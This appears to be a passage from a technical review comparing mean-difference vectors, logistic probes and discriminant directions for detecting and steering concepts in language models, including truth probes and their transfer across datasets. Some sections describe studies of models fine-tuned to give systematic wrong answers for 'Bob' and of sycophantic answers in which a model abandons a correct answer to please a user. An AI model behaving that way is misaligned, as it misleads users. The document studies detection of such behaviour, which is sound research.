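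These gains are hard to interpret because the gate opened by different amounts on neutral sentences and on the test questions. In Qwen, its average opening for the intermediate direction at λ = 10τ was 0.04 on neutral sentences and 0.16 on the questions, compared with 0.89 and 0.67 for δ. The intermediate direction could therefore act more strongly on the questions than its side effect on neutral text suggested.

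### Carrying directions from one model to another

If two models represent truth in similar ways, a direction found in one might work in the other. Their activations have different coordinates and may have different numbers of entries, so we need a map between them. Suppose a matrix M and an offset b predict model B's activation from model A's on the same text, so that x_B ≈ Mx_A + b. Adding δ to A's activation changes the prediction for B by Mδ, because the offset cancels, so we can map a displacement from A to B by multiplying it by M.

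A probe has to score activations from B, but its weights w apply to activations from A. We therefore use a reverse map, N, to estimate A's activation from B's. Apart from a constant, the score is

wᵀ(Nx_B) = (Nᵀw)ᵀx_B,

so the weights to use in B are Nᵀw. If N were the exact inverse of M, this would be the rule for changing the coordinates of a scoring vector. Sadeghi and Becker instead fitted the two maps separately, on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels.

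A direction can lose most of its accuracy or effect when carried between models by the wrong rule. Probes carried into Gemma by the rule for probes reached 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe, but at most 17% when carried by the rule for displacements. Gemma's mean difference, carried into the other models as a displacement, had 62% to 81% of the effect of their own mean differences, but almost none when carried as a probe.

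Three models give six ordered pairs, and testing two concepts on each pair gives twelve combinations. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, while carried mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in eleven of the twelve combinations.

Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive under the rule that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The rule counted a share of at least 80% as strong and one below 50% as weak, and most of the steering results fell between those thresholds. Of the other three cases, both the probe and the mean difference transferred strongly in two, and only the probe did in the third.

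The comparison also favours probes, because AUROC changes little near its maximum even when the classes move noticeably closer together. The probes kept only 65% to 79% of the distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations. By this measure, they kept a larger share than steering did in nine cases instead of eleven. The maps were also less accurate on texts about the concepts than on neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

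The difference between detection and steering was less clear for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker labelled trivia questions by whether any of a model's six answers was correct, then steered towards "unknown" to make the model say "I don't know". On questions where the model had given varying wrong answers, δ raised the share of such replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. The best detector raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly weaker only in LLaMA.

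### Steering along a trained probe

Sadeghi and Becker computed all their directions from a formula, and a trained logistic probe can point elsewhere when the examples are linearly separable. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, steer along the weights of trained probes. If a probe's score is outside a chosen range, they add the shortest push that brings it to the edge of the range:

[(t − wᵀx) / (wᵀw)] w,

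where t is the score at the edge, before conversion to a probability. They repeat this at every layer after the eighth, for each new token.

In Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the probe scores always reached the chosen range, as the formula guarantees, but the generated text matched the targets less closely. Lower target scores for toxicity or negative sentiment gave fewer toxic or negative texts, but even the most extreme targets did not eliminate them. Only switching from English to Spanish covered the whole range. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that being able to read a concept linearly does not guarantee exact linear control.

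Steering changed sentiment over a wider range than toxicity. Probe accuracy doesn't explain this difference, because the toxicity probes were more accurate (about 90%, compared with about 80% for sentiment).

The shortest push may also be part of the problem. In the example with the small but consistent difference, it would change almost only the second entry. If the later layers don't use that entry, the push brings the score to its target without changing the output. Cheng and Amo Alonso did not test the mean difference of their training texts, so their results don't show whether it would have worked better.

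In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train logistic probes with a ridge penalty and use the weights for steering. They choose the penalty that gives the highest accuracy on validation data. Across six models and six datasets, these probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the mean difference at each method's best layer. But the mean difference was more stable when the researchers repeatedly removed a random fifth of the training data. The typical cosine between the resulting directions, averaged over layers, was 0.99 for the mean difference and 0.90 for the probes.

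RAPTOR reports a 100% success rate in its main steering test, but a push counted as successful if the probe's own probability reached an extreme target, and the strength of the push was chosen to reach that target. A separate test used a language model to judge film reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, the target sentiment scored 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with a competing method and 2.88 with RAPTOR. This is better evidence that the probes steer, but the test didn't include the mean difference.

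Choosing the penalty λ by accuracy optimises detection, but Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that steering needs a much larger λ. In RAPTOR, even a very large penalty would not give the mean difference δ. Gao and colleagues divide each entry by its standard deviation before training, then divide each resulting weight by the same standard deviation to return to the original units. As the penalty grows, the direction therefore approaches δ with each entry divided by its variance. In the example with the small but consistent difference, this direction is still almost perpendicular to δ.

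### Concepts that neither direction controls

The mean difference can steer truthfulness and sentiment in these models. For other concepts, both ends of the ridge family may fail. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to make a model answer correctly more often with seven kinds of direction or trained intervention, including a probe's weights and the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. None of the seven consistently changed the success rate on new questions, although the tests were small.

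A probe's confidence may not predict which cases steering will change. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors by medical language models, reports a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence on a case and the effect of steering on it.

Galeone and colleagues found that the mean difference can steer a model the wrong way. They asked Gemma-2-2B questions about real and invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. A linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But adding the mean difference, which pointed from real towards invented entities, made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. A direction built from the output vectors of refusal words such as "cannot" was almost perpendicular to this mean difference (cosine −0.06).

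They had more success mixing two directions built from output vectors, one for detecting invented entities and one for refusal. A direction 15 degrees from the detector towards refusal raised the refusal rate from 13% to 60% on questions about plausible-sounding invented entities, and caused only one false refusal on 55 real questions. But a smaller test of different angles, with 20 invented entities, could not show that 15 degrees was better than using the refusal direction alone.

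The labels may help explain why the mean difference failed here but worked for "unknown". Galeone and colleagues labelled questions by whether the entity exists, then tried to change how the model responds. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, most of the "unknown" examples were questions to which the model already responded that it didn't know. Their mean difference therefore largely separated questions the model would decline from questions it would answer correctly, which is much closer to the behaviour they wanted to change.

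## When another feature moves with the concept

Even when the labels mark the right concept, another feature may often occur with it. Both the mean difference and the discriminant direction then contain some of that feature, and neither reliably contains less of it than the other.

### What the two directions pick up

Suppose an activation is x = ad + bu + noise. Here d is the concept direction, and a is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The vector u is the displacement for one unit of a nuisance feature, and b is how many units are present. If the noise has the same average in both classes, subtracting the class averages gives

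δ = d + (b₁ − b₀)u,

where b₁ and b₀ are the average values of b with and without the concept. For an interfering feature, such as age in the patient example, b₁ and b₀ are equal and the second term disappears. For a confounded feature they differ, so the second term remains.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ also leaves the second term in place, but rescales it by an amount that depends on how much the nuisance feature varies within each class. For example, suppose the concept direction is (2, 0), one unit of the nuisance feature is (0, 1), and the classes differ by one unit of the nuisance feature on average. The mean difference is then (2, 1). If the two entries are uncorrelated within each class and the first has variance 1, the discriminant direction is (2, 0.25) when the second has variance 4, and (2, 4) when it has variance 0.25.

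The last column of the table gives the AUROC on new data in which the correlation is reversed, so that the nuisance feature is one unit lower in examples with the concept. The AUROCs assume Gaussian classes.

| Variance of second entry | Direction | Angle from concept | AUROC, same data | AUROC, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Mean difference | 27° | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 4 | Discriminant | 7° | 0.93 | 0.90 |
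| 0.25 | Mean difference | 27° | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | Discriminant | 63° | 0.98 | 0.50 |

With a variance of 4, whitening shrinks the confounded part, and the discriminant direction is better by every measure. Whitening enlarges the confounded part when the variance is 0.25. The discriminant direction then still performs better on data like the training data, but it is no better than guessing on the new data. Testing on held-out examples from the same source as the training data would not reveal this failure.

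Whitening is particularly risky when an on/off feature follows the label closely, because the feature then hardly varies within a class. Suppose a watermark appears on 60% of the photographs in one class and 40% in the other. If we code its presence as 1 and its absence as 0, the gap between the class means is 0.2 and the within-class variance is 0.24. If it appears on 99% and 1% instead, the gap is 0.98 and the variance is 0.0099. Without other noise in that direction, the gap divided by the variance rises from 0.8 to 99.

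### Features that always occur together

If the nuisance feature is present exactly when the concept is, we can't tell which is which from the activations and labels. In the example, the difference between the classes would then always be (2, 1) plus noise. We would get the same data if (0, 1) were the concept and (2, 0) the nuisance feature, or if (2, 1) were a single concept. Any method that uses only the activations and labels, including one that computes a covariance from them, has the same input in all three cases, so it must return the same direction.

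If the nuisance feature only partly overlaps with the concept and we know its value for each example, we can control for it. When the feature is topic, we can compute a mean difference within each topic, where topic no longer differs between the classes, and average the results. Without topic labels, we have to assume something about what distinguishes nuisance features from the concept.

### Finding nuisance features by comparing many concepts

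*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* assumes that nuisance features also vary among examples of other concepts. Its method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), needs examples of several concepts but no labels for topic or style. To build a vector for a target concept, it does the following:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then average these averages to get a *grand mean*. The target's average minus the grand mean is the target's offset, m.
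2. For each concept, compute a scatter matrix S, which records the average squared distance of its examples from the grand mean in every direction. S equals the concept's own covariance plus a term for its offset.
3. Compute A = S_target − r·S_others, where S_others is the average scatter matrix of the other concepts and r sets how heavily to penalise their variation.
4. Find the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, keep the part of m that lies in the space they span, and discard the rest.

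CCS uses covariance differently from Σ⁻¹δ. Its projection in step 4 only keeps or removes components, while Σ⁻¹ can make a small component many times larger relative to the others. Σ⁻¹ also reduces the weight of any direction along which either labelled class varies, while CCS favours directions along which the target varies more than other concepts do.

The weight r matters because a confounded feature also increases the target's scatter. Suppose a topic is an on/off feature, present in 90% of the target's examples and 20% of the others', with a grand mean close to 20%. The other concepts' scatter along the topic direction is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The target's scatter is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 around its own mean, plus 0.7² = 0.49 for that mean's offset from the grand mean, which gives 0.58. The entry of A for this direction is 0.58 − 0.16r, which is negative only if r is above about 3.6. With r =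 1, the method could keep the topic.

### An experiment with a planted topic

To test whether the projection removes a confounded feature, the researchers used ten concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark. They grouped the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

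With the natural mix, steering along the offset m scored 0.565 on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. With the skewed set, the score fell by 46% to 0.306. The cosine between m and the topic direction was 0.849 in that set, so most of what m added to the activation lay along the topic direction.

The CCS vector from the same skewed data had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, 88% of its score with the natural mix. When the researchers used topic labels to delete the topic component from m, the corrected vector scored 0.583. CCS thus recovered about 86% of the difference in score between the contaminated m and the corrected vector without using topic labels.

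This is good evidence that a confounded feature can badly damage a mean-based vector and that second-order statistics can repair it. But the planted feature suited the method, because topic also varies among the other concepts. If some peculiarity, such as an unusual format, appeared only in the target's texts, the other concepts would give CCS little information it could use to remove that peculiarity.

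The effect of the comparison set's size supports this explanation. In a test on 20 concepts, adding 5 to 10 other concepts to the comparison set improved the score markedly over using only concept-free texts. The score peaked at 0.814 with 20 added concepts and fell with 50. The researchers suggest that a larger set brings in noise and concepts correlated with the target.

### Results on ordinary data

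The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with nothing planted. CCS scored higher than all six competing steering methods, including the mean difference, in all twelve combinations of model and test. The table shows the results for Gemma. The personality and emotion scores measure how strongly the text expressed the target at the best steering strength that kept fluency and relevance above 85 out of 100.

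| Test | No steering | Mean difference | CCS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful × informative (0–100) | 79.5 | 84.8 | 92.2 | 71.9 |
| AxBench (0–2) | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Personality traits (0–100) | 60.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Emotions (0–100) | 23.2 | 78.9 | 89.4 | 76.7 |

On AxBench, CCS beat the mean difference by 0.36 to 0.47 points across the three models, but asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than both. Language models rated most of the answers, so 23 people also rated 296 AxBench responses. The five methods in that study ranked in the same order under human and automatic ratings.

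Part of the gain comes from a better reference point rather than the covariance. The plain mean difference compares texts about the target with concept-free texts, so it includes whatever all the concept texts have in common. Subtracting the grand mean cancels much of this. Adding the projection raised the AxBench score by a further 0.17 to 0.19 for the offset m, and by 0.28 to 0.36 for the plain mean difference.

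CCS also had two more settings to tune for each concept, k and r. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, it still beat the other steering methods in ten of the twelve combinations. Tuning r mattered most on AxBench. With k fixed at 32, tuning r raised Llama's score there from 0.61 to 0.75 but left its TruthfulQA score at 79.9.

The mean difference can pick up features unrelated to the concept. In Qwen3-8B, the researchers looked for the tokens whose output vectors best matched each steering vector for date-related programming. The top tokens for the mean difference were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". For CCS, they included "datetime" and "strftime", which are programming terms for handling dates.

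The experiments show that covariance from many concepts can help remove confounded features. They did not include the discriminant direction, Σ⁻¹δ, so they don't show whether it would have steered better than δ.

### Reading truth in new kinds of text

A related problem arises when a detector's new data differ from its training data. The correlation between the nuisance feature and the label may change, as in the example, and so may the covariance. Researchers have studied this mostly with truth probes, which they train on one set of statements and test on others.

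Marks and Tegmark proposed training on two datasets where one feature, such as truth, is positively correlated with the label in both, while another feature has opposite correlations in the two. For example, inserting "not" into statements about which country a city is in reverses the correlation between truth and the close association of the city with the country. Training on both datasets should cancel the association and keep the truth feature.

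In the numerical example, one dataset has the mean difference (2, 1) and the other has (2, −1). Pooling equal numbers of examples from each gives (2, 0), which is exactly the concept direction. The discriminant direction becomes correct too, because the second entry of the pooled mean difference is zero and whitening can't enlarge it.

In the LLaMA-2 experiments, adding the opposite statements to the training data improved the probes' average accuracy on other datasets. For cities, most of the improvement was on negated Spanish translations, so the probes may just have learned to handle the word "not". The result for numbers is stronger evidence, because adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even though the test sets had nothing to do with comparing numbers. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, every type of probe trained on both kinds of comparison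 was more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations.

The mean difference transferred less well than logistic regression in the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and about equally well in the two larger ones, so leaving out the covariance did little harm to performance on new data in those two. But these results don't show what happens when Σ comes from one dataset and the test statements from another.

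*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), an online report, tested this. It compared eight ways of finding a truth direction in Llama-2-13B-chat, using 18 datasets and ten layers, for about 1,500 probes in total. For each probe and each new dataset, the report divided the probe's accuracy by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. The probe that transferred best, a mean difference, averaged 92.8% on this measure.

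Most of the methods performed similarly, but linear discriminant analysis was clearly worse on new datasets, despite beating the mean difference on the dataset it was trained on. Marks and Tegmark had found the same pattern, according to a comment one of them left below the report. We would expect this if Σ⁻¹ adapts the direction to features of one dataset that differ in the next.

Too little data may also have contributed. Each probe was trained on 400 questions, while the activations have 5,120 entries, so the training data had no within-class variation along most directions. The experiment therefore tested a poorly estimated Σ⁻¹ on new data, and a ridge penalty might have reduced the loss.

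### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* provides a case where two features always occur together in training and then separate. It fine-tuned eight language models on 12 sets of questions, one set at a time, to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". In one set, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 23 + 45 = 78.

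When Alice is in the prompt, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained on those prompts could learn either one. Testing the probe on prompts with Bob, where the two answers can differ, shows which one it learned.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. They reported the *performance gap recovered*, which compares the probe's AUROC with two reference values. The lower value, averaging 0.53, measures how well a probe that has learned Bob's answers detects the correct ones. The upper value, averaging 0.87, comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. Zero means the tested probe was no better than the lower reference, and 1 means it matched the upper one.

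| Readout | Alice to Bob, all questions | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic probe | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Discriminant direction | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Mean difference, contrast pairs | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Logistic probe, contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |

So the probes mostly tracked the correct answer rather than the model's. They usually did so in middle layers, but in later layers some tracked the answer the model was about to output.

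When only the speaker changed, the logistic probe did slightly better than the mean difference. When the questions also became harder, the score fell by 0.13 for the logistic probe and 0.07 for the mean difference, which left them level. The discriminant direction did worst in both tests. It trailed by 0.09 on the hard questions, or about 0.03 in AUROC, which is consistent with the other comparisons but not large.

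The best direction depended on the task and the fine-tuning method. On subtraction, the mean difference recovered 0.68 of the gap, compared with 0.51 for the logistic probe and 0.35 for the discriminant direction. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, the mean difference recovered 0.65, compared with 0.83 for the logistic probe and 0.78 for the discriminant direction. The main experiments trained a small addition to the weights. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the mean difference recovered 0.57 and the logistic probe 0.63.

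They suggest that the worst-case theorem may help explain the robustness of the mean difference δ, since δ has a positive inner product with every informative linear readout. This doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data, where the gap between the average scores is δᵀδ′ and δ′ is the mean difference of the new data. The theorem doesn't rule out a negative gap.

### A cosine that accounts for covariance

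Two probes for truth can have nearly perpendicular weights and still detect the same thing, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) show in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained logistic probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The ordinary cosine between most pairs of probes was near zero, but a probe trained on definitions detected empirical truth with an AUROC of 0.99.

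They replaced the ordinary cosine with one weighted by the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

Here w₁ is a probe trained on one dataset, w₂ is a probe trained on the test dataset, and Σ is the total covariance of the test data. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variance in AUROC on new data, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, it explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%.

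Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work, but much of one follows from the formulas in earlier sections. The covariance of two scores w₁ᵀx and w₂ᵀx is w₁ᵀΣw₂, so the weighted cosine is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If w₂ is the best linear classifier there, it points along Σ⁻¹δ. The numerator is then proportional to w₁ᵀΣΣ⁻¹δ = w₁ᵀδ, which is the gap between the classes' average scores under the first probe. The weighted cosine is therefore proportional to

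w₁ᵀδ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁),

the gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, this ratio determines the AUROC. The trained probes were not exactly discriminant directions, so the relation is only approximate.

This makes the result less surprising and limits its practical use. Computing w₂ requires labels from the test data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the AUROC directly. The measure is more useful for explaining why probes transfer than for predicting whether a probe will work on data without labels.

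It also helps explain when using Σ from another dataset does harm. The activations had 8,192 entries, but most of their variance lay along fewer than 200 directions. A classifier can put large weights on the remaining directions. These weights make the ordinary cosine close to zero, but they hardly affect the scores if the new data also vary little along those directions. If the new data vary more there, the weights add noise or pick up other features.

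Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than chance on two other datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. In one, a model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as a lie. A probe trained on the second dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance, as we would expect when a correlation is reversed.

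Further training can also change how well a probe transfers. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth detected the sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

Ying and colleagues compared the mean difference with logistic regression and discriminant analysis. They chose logistic regression with a weak penalty because it transferred best among the five kinds of truth. They had already used logistic regression to select the layers for this comparison, which may have given it an advantage.

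Sometimes the choice of probe hardly matters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained four kinds of probe (mean difference, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network) on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four probes differed negligibly. If a model represents the truth of plain and negated statements along different directions, a better estimate of Σ from the plain statements won't make the probe work on the negated ones.

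### Matched pairs, balanced data and opposite correlations

The most direct remedy is to change the data so that b₁ and b₀ are equal. Matched pairs do this for every feature the two examples share. In Ying and colleagues' sycophancy data, both examples in a pair have the same question and user biography, and differ only in the answer the user prefers and the answer the model gives.

Pairs also helped with the quirky models. The researchers appended both possible answers to each question and gave the probe the activations for both. This raised the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions from 0.69 to 0.72 for the mean difference and from 0.68 to 0.75 for logistic regression. But a pair can still differ in more than the concept. For example, a true and a false statement about the same city also differ in how closely the two names in each statement are associated.

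When pairs aren't available, researchers can balance the features they know about, but this doesn't correct for features they haven't thought to check. Marks and Tegmark chose the countries in their false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been true more often than not, and a probe could have learned the country instead of the truth. In the planted-topic experiment, the uncorrected offset scored 0.565 with the natural mix of topics, almost as high as the 0.583 from deleting the topic direction using labels.

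Combining datasets with opposite correlations can remove a feature without anyone labelling it in each example, but the correlations rarely cancel exactly. Suppose the nuisance feature differs between classes by +1 unit in the first dataset and −0.5 in the second. Pooling them equally gives a mean difference of (2, 0.25), which is 7 degrees from the concept, compared with 27 for the first dataset alone. If the second entry has a variance of 0.25 in each dataset, the discriminant direction improves from 63 degrees to 18. It improves both because the mean difference in the nuisance feature shrinks and because pooling makes that feature vary more within each class, so whitening amplifies it less.

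Pooling has costs too. Adding negated statements usually made transfer to plain statements slightly worse in LLaMA-2-13B, according to a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*. Pooling can also shorten the mean difference when true and false statements separate in nearly opposite directions in the two datasets, as they do for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in that model. Marks and Tegmark added the combined vector at its natural length, so this shortening may be one reason it steered the model less.

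A single probe trained on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets did about as well on each one as the best individual probe, which is the best evidence for combining datasets when the goal is detection. So one direction works for ordinary truth, sycophancy and the dishonest prompt, even though training on any one of them doesn't find it.

A direction that detects truth across datasets may still work poorly for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along directions from trained probes and measured the log-probability of the correct answer to factual questions minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference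 even more.
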